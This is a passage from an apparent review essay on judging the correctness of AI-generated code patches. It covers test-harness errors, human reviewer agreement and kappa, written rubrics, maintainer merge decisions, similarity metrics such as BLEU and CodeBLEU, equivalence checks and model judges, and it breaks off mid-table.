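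Security tests can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compared five models, and its author later found that five of the tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting those tests raised every model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking. In the Northwestern study, an agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the agent's test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

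### Using fix copies to check the harness

Telling whether a test has wrongly rejected a patch is hard because someone must first establish that the patch is correct. Exact match can do this for some patches with almost no effort. A *fix copy* is a candidate with the same tokens as the reference fix. It produces the same program, so if the reference fix passes the tests, the fix copy must pass them too.

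Nafis applied this idea to the test results that Silva and colleagues had released with RepairLLaMA. He compared tokens after removing comments and whitespace, and kept only bugs where the developer's fix lies entirely within the method that the model rewrites. Without that restriction, a copy might fail simply because it lacked another part of the fix. Many of the copies had failed according to the released data:

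| Released results | Fix copies | Recorded as failing |
|---|---|---|
| RepairLLaMA study, Defects4J | 1,871 | 201 (10.7%) |
| RepairLLaMA study, HumanEval-Java | 2,849 | 440 (15.4%) |
| RepairBench, a leaderboard of 35 models | 2,197 | 56 (2.5%) |

On Defects4J, these failures were concentrated in a few models. GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA both produced fix copies for 51 of the bugs. On those bugs, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies are recorded as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. With each bug weighted equally, the gap is 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 37.5). If each model's other correct patches failed at the same rate as its copies, the recorded passes would include about two-thirds of GPT-4's correct patches and nearly all of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models' pass rates would then be unfair to GPT-4.

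The data lists 82 of the 88 failing GPT-4 copies as failing to compile. In 101 of the 107 bug-and-model pairs with a failing copy, other patches by the same model for the same bug did compile, so the code for the affected bugs could usually be built. The harness may have inserted some answers into the source file incorrectly, but this check cannot show the cause.

Nafis then re-ran 80 recorded failures to see whether they would recur. These came from the 40 groups of copies he had found, which differ from the developer's fix only in local names or annotations. Of the 71 that gave a pass or fail result, 68 passed the bug-exposing tests in both runs. On HumanEval-Java, he ran the exact text of 185 copies recorded as failing, and all of them passed every test.

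Most of the other recorded failures were real. Nafis re-ran a random sample of 160 of them from the five model configurations with the most failing copies. Of the 152 that reached a verdict, 147 failed again and 5 passed (3.3%). This is consistent with the high failure rate among GPT-4's copies, because most failing patches are wrong and would fail in any harness. A harness can therefore reject a large share of correct patches even when few of its recorded failures are mistakes. A random sample of failures can easily miss this problem, but copies of the fix reveal it because they should all have passed.

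Benchmark builders usually run the reference fix to check that it passes. This confirms that the tests accept the correct program, but it may not exercise the code that inserts a model's answer into the source file. Model answers identical to the reference fix go through the same process as every other candidate, so counting their test results separately for each model shows whether the harness handles all models alike.

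The check only works if models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix. They mostly do that for small fixes, so the check reveals less about how the harness handles large ones. It also can't detect a harness that accepts wrong patches. Submitting the buggy code unchanged helps with that, because the harness should reject it.

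## How people judge patches, and how far they agree

When a patch passes the tests but doesn't match the reference fix, usually only a person can say whether it is correct. Nafis counts human review among the few kinds of evidence that can confirm such a patch is correct. But reviewers make mistakes, and studies ask them different questions.

### What reviewers see and how they settle disagreements

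In many repair studies, the reviewers are the researchers who built the tool. They compare each patch that passed the tests with the reference fix and decide whether the two behave the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed this procedure for their repair tool, Recoder, in *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair*. Two of them examined each patch separately, and a patch counted as correct only if both accepted it.

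For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Le, Bao and colleagues instead recruited 35 outside professional developers, who had an average of three and a half years' experience. A web page showed the candidate patch beside the reference fix, with links to the source files and the project, the failing tests and their output. The developers were asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent. They could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and add a reason. Five developers judged each of 189 patches, an average of 27 patches per person. Each developer had agreed to give up to an hour, so they had little more than two minutes per patch.

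In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google had three reviewers judge each patch and discuss any disagreement until they reached a verdict. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave each patch to one maintainer to review. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into a project.

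| Study | Reviewers | Judgements per patch | If reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | the tool's own developers | 2 | the patch counts as incorrect |
| Silva and colleagues | researchers | 2 | a third reviewer decides |
| Le and colleagues | outside developers | 5 | the majority decides |
| Shi and colleagues | researchers | 3 | they discuss it and agree on a verdict |
| METR | project maintainers | 1 | cannot arise |

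The rule for settling disagreements, shown in the last column, affects the score. If two reviewers split over a patch, Zhu and colleagues reject it, while the third reviewer used by Silva and colleagues might accept it. If a paper doesn't state its rule, readers can't tell how the hardest patches were treated.

### Three different questions

Reviewers in these studies answered one of three questions:

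- Does the patch behave like the reference fix? Zhu and colleagues and Le and colleagues asked this.
- Does the patch do what the software is required to do? Shi and colleagues came close to this by giving reviewers a written list of requirements for each bug.
- Would you merge the patch, that is, accept it into the project? METR asked this.

A task from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, shows how the answers can differ. A program that saves tables in the format of the statistics package Stata silently accepts types of data that the format doesn't support. The issue asks for an explicit error. A reviewer's request adds that the message should name the unsupported type. In outline, two possible repairs are:

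```python
raise NotImplementedError("unsupported type")             # repair 1
raise NotImplementedError(f"unsupported type: {dtype}")   # repair 2, as in the reference
```

Repair 1 does everything the issue asks. A strict reviewer would say it doesn't behave like the reference because its error message is different, and a maintainer who wanted the message to include the type's name would ask for a change. A reviewer who routinely ignores error messages would call the two repairs equivalent.

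Asking whether a patch behaves like the reference removes exact match's dependence on the developer's wording but keeps its dependence on the developer's choices. The candidate can use different code, but it must still produce the results that one developer's program produces. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, show what happens when someone applies that rule strictly. They generated tests from the developers' fixed programs and flagged any patch that behaved differently in a test. Six of the patches they flagged turned out to be acceptable, for reasons such as these:

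- For the bug Math-93, a patch calculated a logarithm by a mathematically equivalent route. The developer's program looks up stored answers for small inputs, so the two results differed in the last digits (15.104412573075518 against 15.104412573075516).
- For Math-73, the test set a tolerance to about −1,397. The program compares this tolerance with absolute values, so a negative setting makes no sense and no user should expect a particular result.
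- For two Lang-7 patches, the program raised the right exception from a different function.
- For Math-86, the patch raised an error on an illegal value that the developer's program silently ignores. Ye and colleagues suggest that this patch may be better than the developer's.

A strict equivalence rule rejects all of these patches, including the one that may improve on the reference. The raters of SeCuRepair's patches also compared them with the developer's fix, but scored their similarity on a scale from 1 to 5.

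Asking about requirements avoids this problem, but the reviewer then needs to know them. This is largely why Wang, Pradel and Liu left most of the patches they examined by hand undecided. Reviewers often work out the requirements from the reference fix, so their judgements still partly depend on it.

### How far 35 developers agreed

All five developers gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62%) in the study by Le and colleagues, judging 95 incorrect and 23 correct. For another 37 patches, the only dissent came from developers who answered "I don't know". On the remaining 34 (18%), at least one developer judged the patch correct and another judged it incorrect. A majority gave the same answer for all but two of the 189 patches.

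Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had differed from the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them that they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to the majority's. Of the three who kept theirs, one was unsure about a complicated expression, another pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and the last thought the two patches had similar intentions. More time or a second look might therefore remove some disagreements, but the reviewer who noticed the small difference would need a clearer rule.

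Wu and colleagues point out that none of the 35 developers maintained the projects concerned, so even a unanimous verdict from them isn't direct evidence of what the software was supposed to do.

Researchers who had built some of the repair tools had already labelled the patches, so Le and colleagues could compare those labels with the developers' judgements. The two agreed on 105 of the 118 patches (89%) on which the developers were unanimous. Of the other 13, the researchers had marked seven "unknown" and six correct, while all five developers judged all 13 incorrect.

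The 89% agreement is mostly on patches that both groups rejected, so it overstates how reliable the researchers' labels are for patches they called correct. Of the 118 patches, the researchers had labelled 29 correct, and the developers unanimously rejected six of those (21%). This error rate is more relevant because a repair tool's published score counts the patches labelled correct. The researchers never rejected a patch that all five developers accepted.

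One disputed patch is for a stopwatch class. The `stop` method should record the time only if the watch is running, because a suspended watch already has its stopping time:

```java
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)   // developer
if (-1 == stopTime)                       // repair tool
    stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

The researchers accepted the tool's condition, but the outside developers rejected it. The two conditions are equivalent only if `stopTime` is always −1 when the watch is running and never −1 when it is suspended. These lines don't show whether that is true, so a reviewer has to read every method that changes either variable.

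### What kappa measures

Two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they barely look at the patches. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two reviewers, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

*p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of patches on which the reviewers agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

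The researchers' labels and the developers' unanimous verdicts make a good worked example:

| Label | Developers | Researchers | Chance that both give this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 95 of 118 (80.5%) | 82 of 118 (69.5%) | 55.9% |
| Correct | 23 of 118 (19.5%) | 29 of 118 (24.6%) | 4.8% |
| Unknown | 0 | 7 of 118 (5.9%) | 0% |

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 60.7% of the patches. The actual agreement was 89.0%, so kappa is (0.890 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607), or 0.72.

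Among the 35 developers, kappa averaged 0.69 across pairs of reviewers. That counts as "substantial" agreement on one common scale and "fair" on another. These labels are conventions, so the number and how the researchers obtained it are more informative.

Studies with more than two reviewers per patch often report Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha instead. Both also correct for agreement by chance, and alpha can handle missing answers. For the 35 developers, alpha was 0.73 with the "I don't know" answers left out.

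### Why a kappa of 0.98 can mislead

Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.98 for the two researchers who reviewed Recoder's patches. On the older version of Defects4J, 94 of the tool's patches passed the tests and the researchers judged 51 of them correct. If the kappa covers those 94 patches, the researchers disagreed on one of them.

That is far better agreement than the 35 developers achieved, but the labels aren't necessarily more accurate. Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, and two reviewers who make the same mistake will still agree. Colleagues who built a tool together are likely to share assumptions about which differences matter. They also have an interest in accepting its patches, and kappa won't reveal this bias if they are equally generous.

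Easy patches can also raise kappa. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 patches. Both accept 40 that are copies of the reference fix and reject 40 that are obviously broken. Each accepts half of the remaining 20, and they agree on ten of those, as expected by chance. They therefore agree on 90% of all patches, while chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is 0.8, although they did no better than chance on the only patches that required human judgement.

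Copies of the reference fix make up much of some datasets. Of the 257 patches labelled correct in the collection that Ye and colleagues studied, 160 had the same code as the reference apart from formatting and comments. Researchers reporting agreement should therefore exclude exact matches, which a program can identify, and calculate kappa for the rest.

### Label errors that generated tests exposed

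Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches for Defects4J bugs from 14 repair tools. Other researchers had already labelled 257 correct and 381 overfitting. Ye's team used two programs to generate about 4.5 million tests, taking the expected results from the developer's fixed code. They flagged for checking any patch that failed a test the developer's code passed.

The tests flagged none of the 160 patches that matched the reference. They flagged 16 of the other 97, which researchers had judged equivalent by reading. Six of the 16 were the false alarms described earlier. The other ten patches were wrong, and the researchers who had originally labelled them correct confirmed this. The ten errors came from six of the 14 tools, so no single team made them all.

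People had mislabelled at least 10% of the patches they judged equivalent. The tests could have missed other mislabelled patches, since they caught only 274 (72%) of the 381 patches already known to be overfitting.

Two of the errors concerned Lang-43, a bug in code that reads text patterns. The developer added a call that moves past a quotation mark:

```java
int start = pos.getIndex();
char[] c = pattern.toCharArray();
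if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);   // added by the developer
```

The repair tool CapGen produced this fix exactly, along with two other patches that put the same call one or two lines earlier, before the `if`. CapGen's developers labelled all three correct. But the earlier call runs whether or not there is a quotation mark, and on some inputs the program runs out of memory. Exact match accepts only the correct patch, so here it was more accurate than the developers.

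Label errors of this kind also make exact match look worse than it is. With the original labels, it misses 97 of 257 correct patches (38%). After removing the ten mislabelled patches, it misses 87 of 247 (35%). The rate falls because all the known mistakes were among patches that didn't match.

Agreement after discussion doesn't always settle a case. For the time-series bug Chart-3, three tools produced the same patch, which takes SimFix's approach rather than the developer's. One team had labelled it correct, another overfitting and the third unknown. The independent developers recruited by Le and colleagues judged it incorrect. After discussing it with Ye and colleagues by email, the two teams that had not accepted it agreed that it was correct. Yet Le and colleagues also list a Chart-3 patch from one of those tools among those whose output differed from the reference's on a generated test.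 Whether such a difference matters depends on the program's intended behaviour, which nobody had written down.

### What a shared rubric changes

Shi and colleagues tested whether writing the requirements down would help. They took 52 patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. These tools check a running program for errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored there. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug.

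Three of the researchers each read the bug reports and reference fixes and wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a valid fix must do. They judged all 52 patches twice, once with their own rubrics and once with a colleague's. They then discussed their disagreements, designed a common template and wrote improved rubrics. Three new reviewers used the improved rubrics to judge the same patches.

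| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, each using their own rubrics | 0.31 |
| The same reviewer, using their own rubrics and then a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two reviewers using rubrics that one of them wrote | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new reviewers using the improved rubrics | 0.66 |

The second row shows that when the rubric changed, reviewers disagreed with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as they disagreed with one another. Much of the disagreement therefore came from different ideas about what a valid fix required, although reviewers also sometimes misunderstood the code.

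The experiment covered only five bugs, and the researchers wrote the improved rubrics after arguing over the same patches that the new reviewers would judge, so agreement on new patches might be lower. In a larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs, with an improved rubric for each bug, three reviewers were unanimous on 81 patches (70%), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60.

A shared rubric can also lead all reviewers to make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues give an example rubric for a bug in which the program reads a variable before setting it. The rubric requires the patch to set the variable where it is declared. Setting it in every constructor (the code that runs when an object is created) could also fix the bug, but a reviewer following the rubric would have to reject that patch. When Shi and colleagues had a language model draft rubrics for 50 bugs, people had to loosen ten that accepted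 only fixes resembling the developer's. A careless rubric therefore has the same flaw as exact-match scoring. The rubrics were meant to guide both people and a model acting as judge.

Reviewers disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches before discussing them, and Shi and colleagues recorded the reasons:

| Reason for disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Someone overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
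| The patch included changes that the fix didn't need | 9 |
| The rubric was unclear or incomplete | 8 |
| Reviewers differed on whether the code worked | 2 |

Using a rubric, the reviewers rarely disagreed about whether the code worked. They disagreed more often about unnecessary changes, which concerned what a good patch should look like.

### What maintainers want besides working code

Maintainers often ask for changes to a patch that already solves the reported problem. In an example from He and colleagues, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. The patch worked, but it changed a public interface that other people's programs relied on, so a reviewer suggested adding an optional parameter instead.

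*SWE-Gate* turns such requests into tests. He and colleagues used a language model to extract requirements from real review comments, and an agent then planted bugs in other projects where the same requirement would make sense. Each of the 303 tasks has one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. Each also has two sample patches, one that passes only the bug test and one that passes both, which shows the tests measure different things.

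Four models attempted every task with the requirement stated in the instructions. Of the 644 patches that passed the test for the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, produced 227 passing patches, of which 67 (30%) broke it. When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the instructions, the published percentages imply that 346 of 706 passing patches (49%) broke it. Some patches therefore broke the requirement because the instructions didn't include what reviewers wanted, but many broke it even when it was stated.

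Half of the tasks have requirements about errors, such as which exception to raise or what its message should contain. Reviewers in repair studies often allow differences in these details, so a label of "correct" from such a study doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept the patch.

No maintainer judged the patches in *SWE-Gate*, though. *SWE-Gate* took its requirements from real comments, but moved them to different projects and checked them with tests. It also left out requests about naming and formatting, which a test can't easily check. The 34% figure is the share of patches that broke one particular testable requirement, so it isn't an estimate of how many a maintainer would reject.

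METR had four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

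METR found that reviewers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after it allowed for inconsistency among reviewers. Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher, because reviewers rejected many of the additional passing patches for code quality alone. A study that uses merge decisions to measure correctness therefore needs to separate rejections for faults from rejections for code quality.

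METR measured the inconsistency by mixing in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated the 47 patches 90% of the way to something they would merge. Standards may have changed since the original merges, and maintainers differ over finishing touches.

To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the adjusted test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. But the 68% is based on only 47 human patches. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would give the same model an adjusted score between 43% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include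 this uncertainty.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write patches that maintainers would accept.

Acceptance also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. The odds of needing a later fix are 1.62 times as high for merged changes written by AI agents as for those written by people. If 10% of the human changes needed a later fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The ratio alone doesn't show whether reviewers overlooked more faults in the agents' work or the agents were given different kinds of task. Meta's acceptance rates for its code-review tool have the same limitation, because an engineer can accept a patch before anyone notices its fault.

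## Automatic substitutes: similarity scores, equivalence checks and model judges

Many vulnerability datasets have no tests, and having five developers spend two minutes each on thousands of patches takes hundreds of hours. An evaluator who can't run tests or pay reviewers can measure how closely a candidate resembles the reference fix, try to establish that the two behave the same, or ask a language model to judge whether the candidate is correct.

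### Edit similarity and BLEU

Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *Suggesting Code Edits in Interactive Machine Learning Notebooks Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition:

$$\text{edit similarity}=1-\frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

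The reference fix for the array bug, `if (xs.length > i)`, has 18 characters. The unfixed line, candidate F, has one extra character (`=`), so it scores 1 − 1/19, or 0.95. Candidate E, which wrongly refuses the last item, has four extra characters and scores 1 − 4/22, or 0.82. Candidate C is correct but has five extra characters, so it scores only 1 − 5/23, or 0.78.

BLEU compares runs of tokens instead of characters. For each run length from one to four, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference (*p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>), and then combines the shares:

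$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

*BP* penalises candidates shorter than the reference, and equals 1 for all the candidates here. F shares 7 of its 8 single tokens with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/8, and its fourth root is 0.59.

| Candidate | Correct? | Characters to change | Edit similarity | BLEU |
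|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, unchanged | no | 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| E, refuses the last item | no | 4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| C, subtracts one | yes | 5 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| D, negated condition | yes | 11 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both scores rank the two wrong candidates above the two correct ones. D gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference, although many implementations adjust the formula to avoid zeros.

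Comparing more code makes the problem worse, because unrepaired code scores higher when the fix is a smaller share of the code compared. If the same line were in a 500-character function and the scorer compared whole functions, F would have an edit similarity of 0.998 and C 0.990.

### CodeBLEU's four components

CodeBLEU adds information about the structure of the code. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

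$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{weight}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{ast}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{df}$$

- BLEU is the score defined above.
- BLEU<sub>weight</sub> looks only at single tokens, and counts keywords such as `if` and `return` five times as heavily as other tokens.
- Match<sub>ast</sub> is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree. It drops the leaves of the tree, so names don't matter.
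- Match<sub>df</sub> is the share of the reference's data-flow links that the candidate also has. A link records which variable a value came from, with the variables relabelled in order of appearance.

*CodeBLEU* shows why the data-flow component is needed with an example function that should return the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. The function scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax-tree match, but its data flow differs from the correct version's because the returned value comes from a different source.

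Comparing data flow doesn't help detect the array bug, because changing `>=` to `>` doesn't change where any value comes from. Comparing syntax trees doesn't help either, because the operator is a leaf and the comparison drops the leaves. If a scorer compared the whole function, the unfixed code would get full marks on both components. The paper starts with equal weights but recommends 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for general use. With those weights, the syntax-tree and data-flow components alone would give the unfixed code 0.8 out of 1.

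Cai and Jiang scored unchanged buggy code as if it were the fix, and it got a CodeBLEU of 75.94 on their Defects4J test set and 91.10 on ManySStuBs4J, a collection of simple Java bugs, with no exact matches on either. On Defects4J, a version of the CodeT5+ model that exactly matched 14% of the fixes had a CodeBLEU of 75.41, slightly lower than the unchanged code. A published CodeBLEU of 75 therefore means little without the unchanged code's score for comparison.

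One remedy is to score the edits instead of the whole output. SARI, one of the measures in *Directional Diffusion-Style Code Editing Pre-training* (2025), does this by comparing the output with both the input and the reference. F makes no edits, so it gets no credit for the character that should have been deleted, though SARI also gives credit for text that the model correctly left unchanged. C and D would still lose points because their edits differ from the developer's.

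### How the scores compare with human ratings and tests

*CodeBLEU* includes a small study of bug fixing. Ten people rated the outputs of three models on 50 bugs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The models date from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.35 | 80.81 | 3.0% | 1.38 |
| Transformer | 91.40 | 82.16 | 7.0% | 1.55 |
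| Transformer with CodeBERT | 92.80 | 83.85 | 17.6% | 2.02 |

Exact match correlated most closely with the human ratings (0.999), followed by CodeBLEU (0.979) and BLEU (0.923). These correlations are weak evidence for choosing between the measures, because they come from three models that every measure ranks in the same order. The paper explains the result by arguing that small bugs usually have one natural fix and that the raters scored with that fix in mind, which would favour exact match. The more useful finding is that people gave the best model only 2 out of 5 when its BLEU was almost 93 out of 100.

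A model's similarity scores can also rise while it repairs fewer bugs. Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3b, a small and now old model, on about 129,000 developers' fixes. On fixes held back from training, its CodeBLEU rose from 0.45 to 0.65 and its exact-match rate from 0 to 26%. But the number of HumanEval-Java bugs for which it produced a plausible patch fell from 94 to 64, and on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs, the number fell from 33 to 15. On Defects4J it rose from 72 to 80. The experiment shows that a model can get better at imitating one collection of fixes and worse at repairing other code, and neither CodeBLEU nor exact match revealed the decline here. It doesn't show that CodeBLEU misjudged particular patches, because the similarity scores and the tests cover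 different bugs.

Results on other coding tasks are mixed. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) examined programs translated from low-level assembly code and compiled back. Programs with BLEU scores above 0.9 frequently failed a check of their results, while programs below 0.7 often passed. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) summarises an earlier study of short Python functions in which edit similarity followed human ratings better than BLEU did. Test results did better than either, and combining them with edit similarity worked best. Similarity scores had an advantage in that study that they lack in program repair, because the models wrote each function from scratch and had no nearly correct version to copy.

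### Similarity as a way to compare and train models

Graded scores are most useful when exact match is close to zero for every model. This was the case for Yang and colleagues after they separated their training and test projects. On vulnerabilities from unseen projects, VulMaster scored 11.6 on CodeBLEU, GPT-4o 23.4 and SeCuRepair 31.3. Human ratings put the three systems in the same order, which partly supports the score, although the raters were also judging similarity to the developer's fix.

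The raters gave GPT-4o 2.63 and SeCuRepair 2.83 out of 5, a much smaller gap than in their CodeBLEU scores. SeCuRepair's training may explain the difference, because it rewarded similarity in text, syntax tree and data flow, all of which CodeBLEU measures.

Graded scores also give a model something to learn from when it never reproduces a fix exactly. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on GitHub issues without running any code. A badly formatted answer received a reward of −1. For any other answer, the reward was the similarity between the model's patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1, calculated by Python's text-comparison library `difflib`. The model made 16 attempts at each issue, and training shifted it towards the attempts that scored above the average for that issue.

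A second version of the model received a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other well-formed patch. Its average reward was still about zero when training ended. If all 16 attempts get zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing about which repair was closest. This version learned the required format about as well as the first but was worse at repair.

The model trained on similarity solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 patches per issue and using automatically written tests to help choose one. That score was high for an openly available model of its size in early 2025. In a simpler comparison, each model received the relevant files and wrote one repair. The original Llama solved 5.4%, a version trained conventionally on worked examples solved 29.6%, and the version trained on similarity solved 34.8%. The comparison with the conventionally trained version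 is fairer, because only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in a usable format. Since tests decided these scores, rewarding similarity improved the model's ability to write patches that pass tests.

Yang and colleagues argue that a text-based reward like this penalises valid patches written differently. SeCuRepair's reward is the average of four similarities:

$$R=\tfrac14\left(\text{BLEU}+\text{Sim}_{AST}+\text{Sim}_{DFG}+\text{Sim}_{CFG}\right)$$

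The first three compare text, syntax trees and data flow in much the same way as CodeBLEU. The fourth compares control flow, the routes a program can take through its branches and loops. Comparing two control-flow graphs exactly would take too long during training, so the reward uses a faster approximation based on small patterns in each graph. A patch that a parser can't read gets zero.

Replacing a BLEU-only reward with this mixture raised the model's CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67%. This is weak evidence that the repairs improved, because the mixture adds two components that CodeBLEU also measures. A fairer test would have compared the two versions of the model by human rating or by running the patches.

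Both papers acknowledge that their rewards still favour resemblance to the developer's patch. Wei and colleagues write that their reward may keep a model from exploring "alternative, functional equivalent solutions". For the TensorFlow vulnerability CVE-2021-29513, SeCuRepair correctly checked `!descr->fields` where the developer had written `descr->fields == nullptr`. A patch that copied the developer's but used `!=` instead of `==` would reject valid input and still pass the null pointer on, yet it would get a higher reward than SeCuRepair's because it differs from the developer's by a single token.

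### Checking whether two patches behave the same

An equivalence check should accept `!descr->fields` and reject the reversed comparison. The cheapest kind rewrites both patches into a standard, or canonical, form and then compares them. For the array bug, two rules are enough:

```text
D:  !(i >= n)     becomes   n > i
C:  n - 1 >= i    becomes   n > i
```

The first rule is safe for any whole numbers. The second is safe here only because `n` is the length of an array and can't be negative. Subtracting one from the lowest Java integer wraps round to the highest, so if `n` had that lowest value, `n - 1 >= i` would be true and `n > i` false. A scorer that applied the second rule to every integer would accept some incorrect patches.

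*Differential testing* runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference fix supplies the expected results, so no existing test suite is needed, but someone still has to build the program. For the array bug, trying every array length from 0 to 3 with every position from 0 to 3 gives 16 inputs. C and D match the reference on all of them, E differs on three and F on four.

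Real programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tool or a model has to pick promising ones. PatchDiff and the generated tests of Ye and colleagues both worked this way, and both missed some wrong patches and flagged some acceptable ones.

A formal proof can cover every input. For the array bug, the proof must show that `n - 1 >= i` and `n > i` agree for all whole numbers when `n` is at least zero, which takes one line of algebra. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes an approach from earlier work on *proof-carrying code*, in which an untrusted system writes the proof and a small, simple program checks it. A language model could write the proof, and because the program checks it, nobody would have to trust the model.

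Proofs are much harder to apply to a whole project. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, point out that someone must first formally describe how the language behaves, which is impractical for ordinary repositories that mix several frameworks and languages. Even when a proof of equivalence is possible, it shows only that the patch behaves the same as the reference fix, which may itself be wrong.

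### Asking a model to compare two patches

A language model can read a candidate patch and the reference fix and predict whether they would behave the same, without running the code or proving them equivalent. Ugare and Chandra at Meta tested this on 200 patches that an agent using Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified. Half had passed the benchmark's tests and half had failed. The judge was given the issue, the candidate and the reference, and had to predict whether both patches would get the same test results. Agent versions of the judge could also search the project and read the tests, but couldn't run them.

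| What the judge did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also received the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the project as an agent | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored the project and filled in a template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

One comparison method treated a patch as correct if its `difflib` similarity to the reference was above a cut-off. The best cut-off, 0.4, gave 73% accuracy on 200 patches. It was chosen using those same patches, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

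The template made the judge write down what each patch changed, trace what each test would do with it and only then give a verdict. A Django task about two-digit years shows why this helped. The two patches were:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

Without the template, the judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and concluded that both patches gave the same result. With the template, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` function there, which expects a date. Patch 1 crashes because it passes that function a number.

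Opus 4.5 still got 14 of the 200 wrong with the template. It sometimes failed to follow the code all the way through, or guessed what an outside library did from its function names. In other cases it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

The 93% measures agreement with SWE-bench's tests, which also accept some wrong patches. If the judge correctly rejected an overfitting patch, the study would count that as a mistake. The study also used an even split of passing and failing patches, and the judge's approvals would be less reliable if most patches were wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 93% of correct patches and 93% of wrong ones, but only 100 of 1,000 patches are correct. It would accept 93 correct patches and 63 wrong ones, so about 40% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

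### Judging against a written rubric

In November 2025, Shi and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with human verdicts on the 115 patches that three reviewers had judged. Each patch had already passed the test that exposed its bug. The researchers gave the model the bug report, the candidate patch and the rubric for that bug, but not the reference fix.

Gemini had also drafted the rubrics, one for each bug, from the bug report and the reference fix. One developer then corrected each draft and recorded the reasons, and a second checked the changes. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly through deletions. In 31 drafts they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't have to meet, such as "changes must be minimal", and in nine they corrected factual errors, including wrong explanations of the bug.

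The published figures give these counts:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
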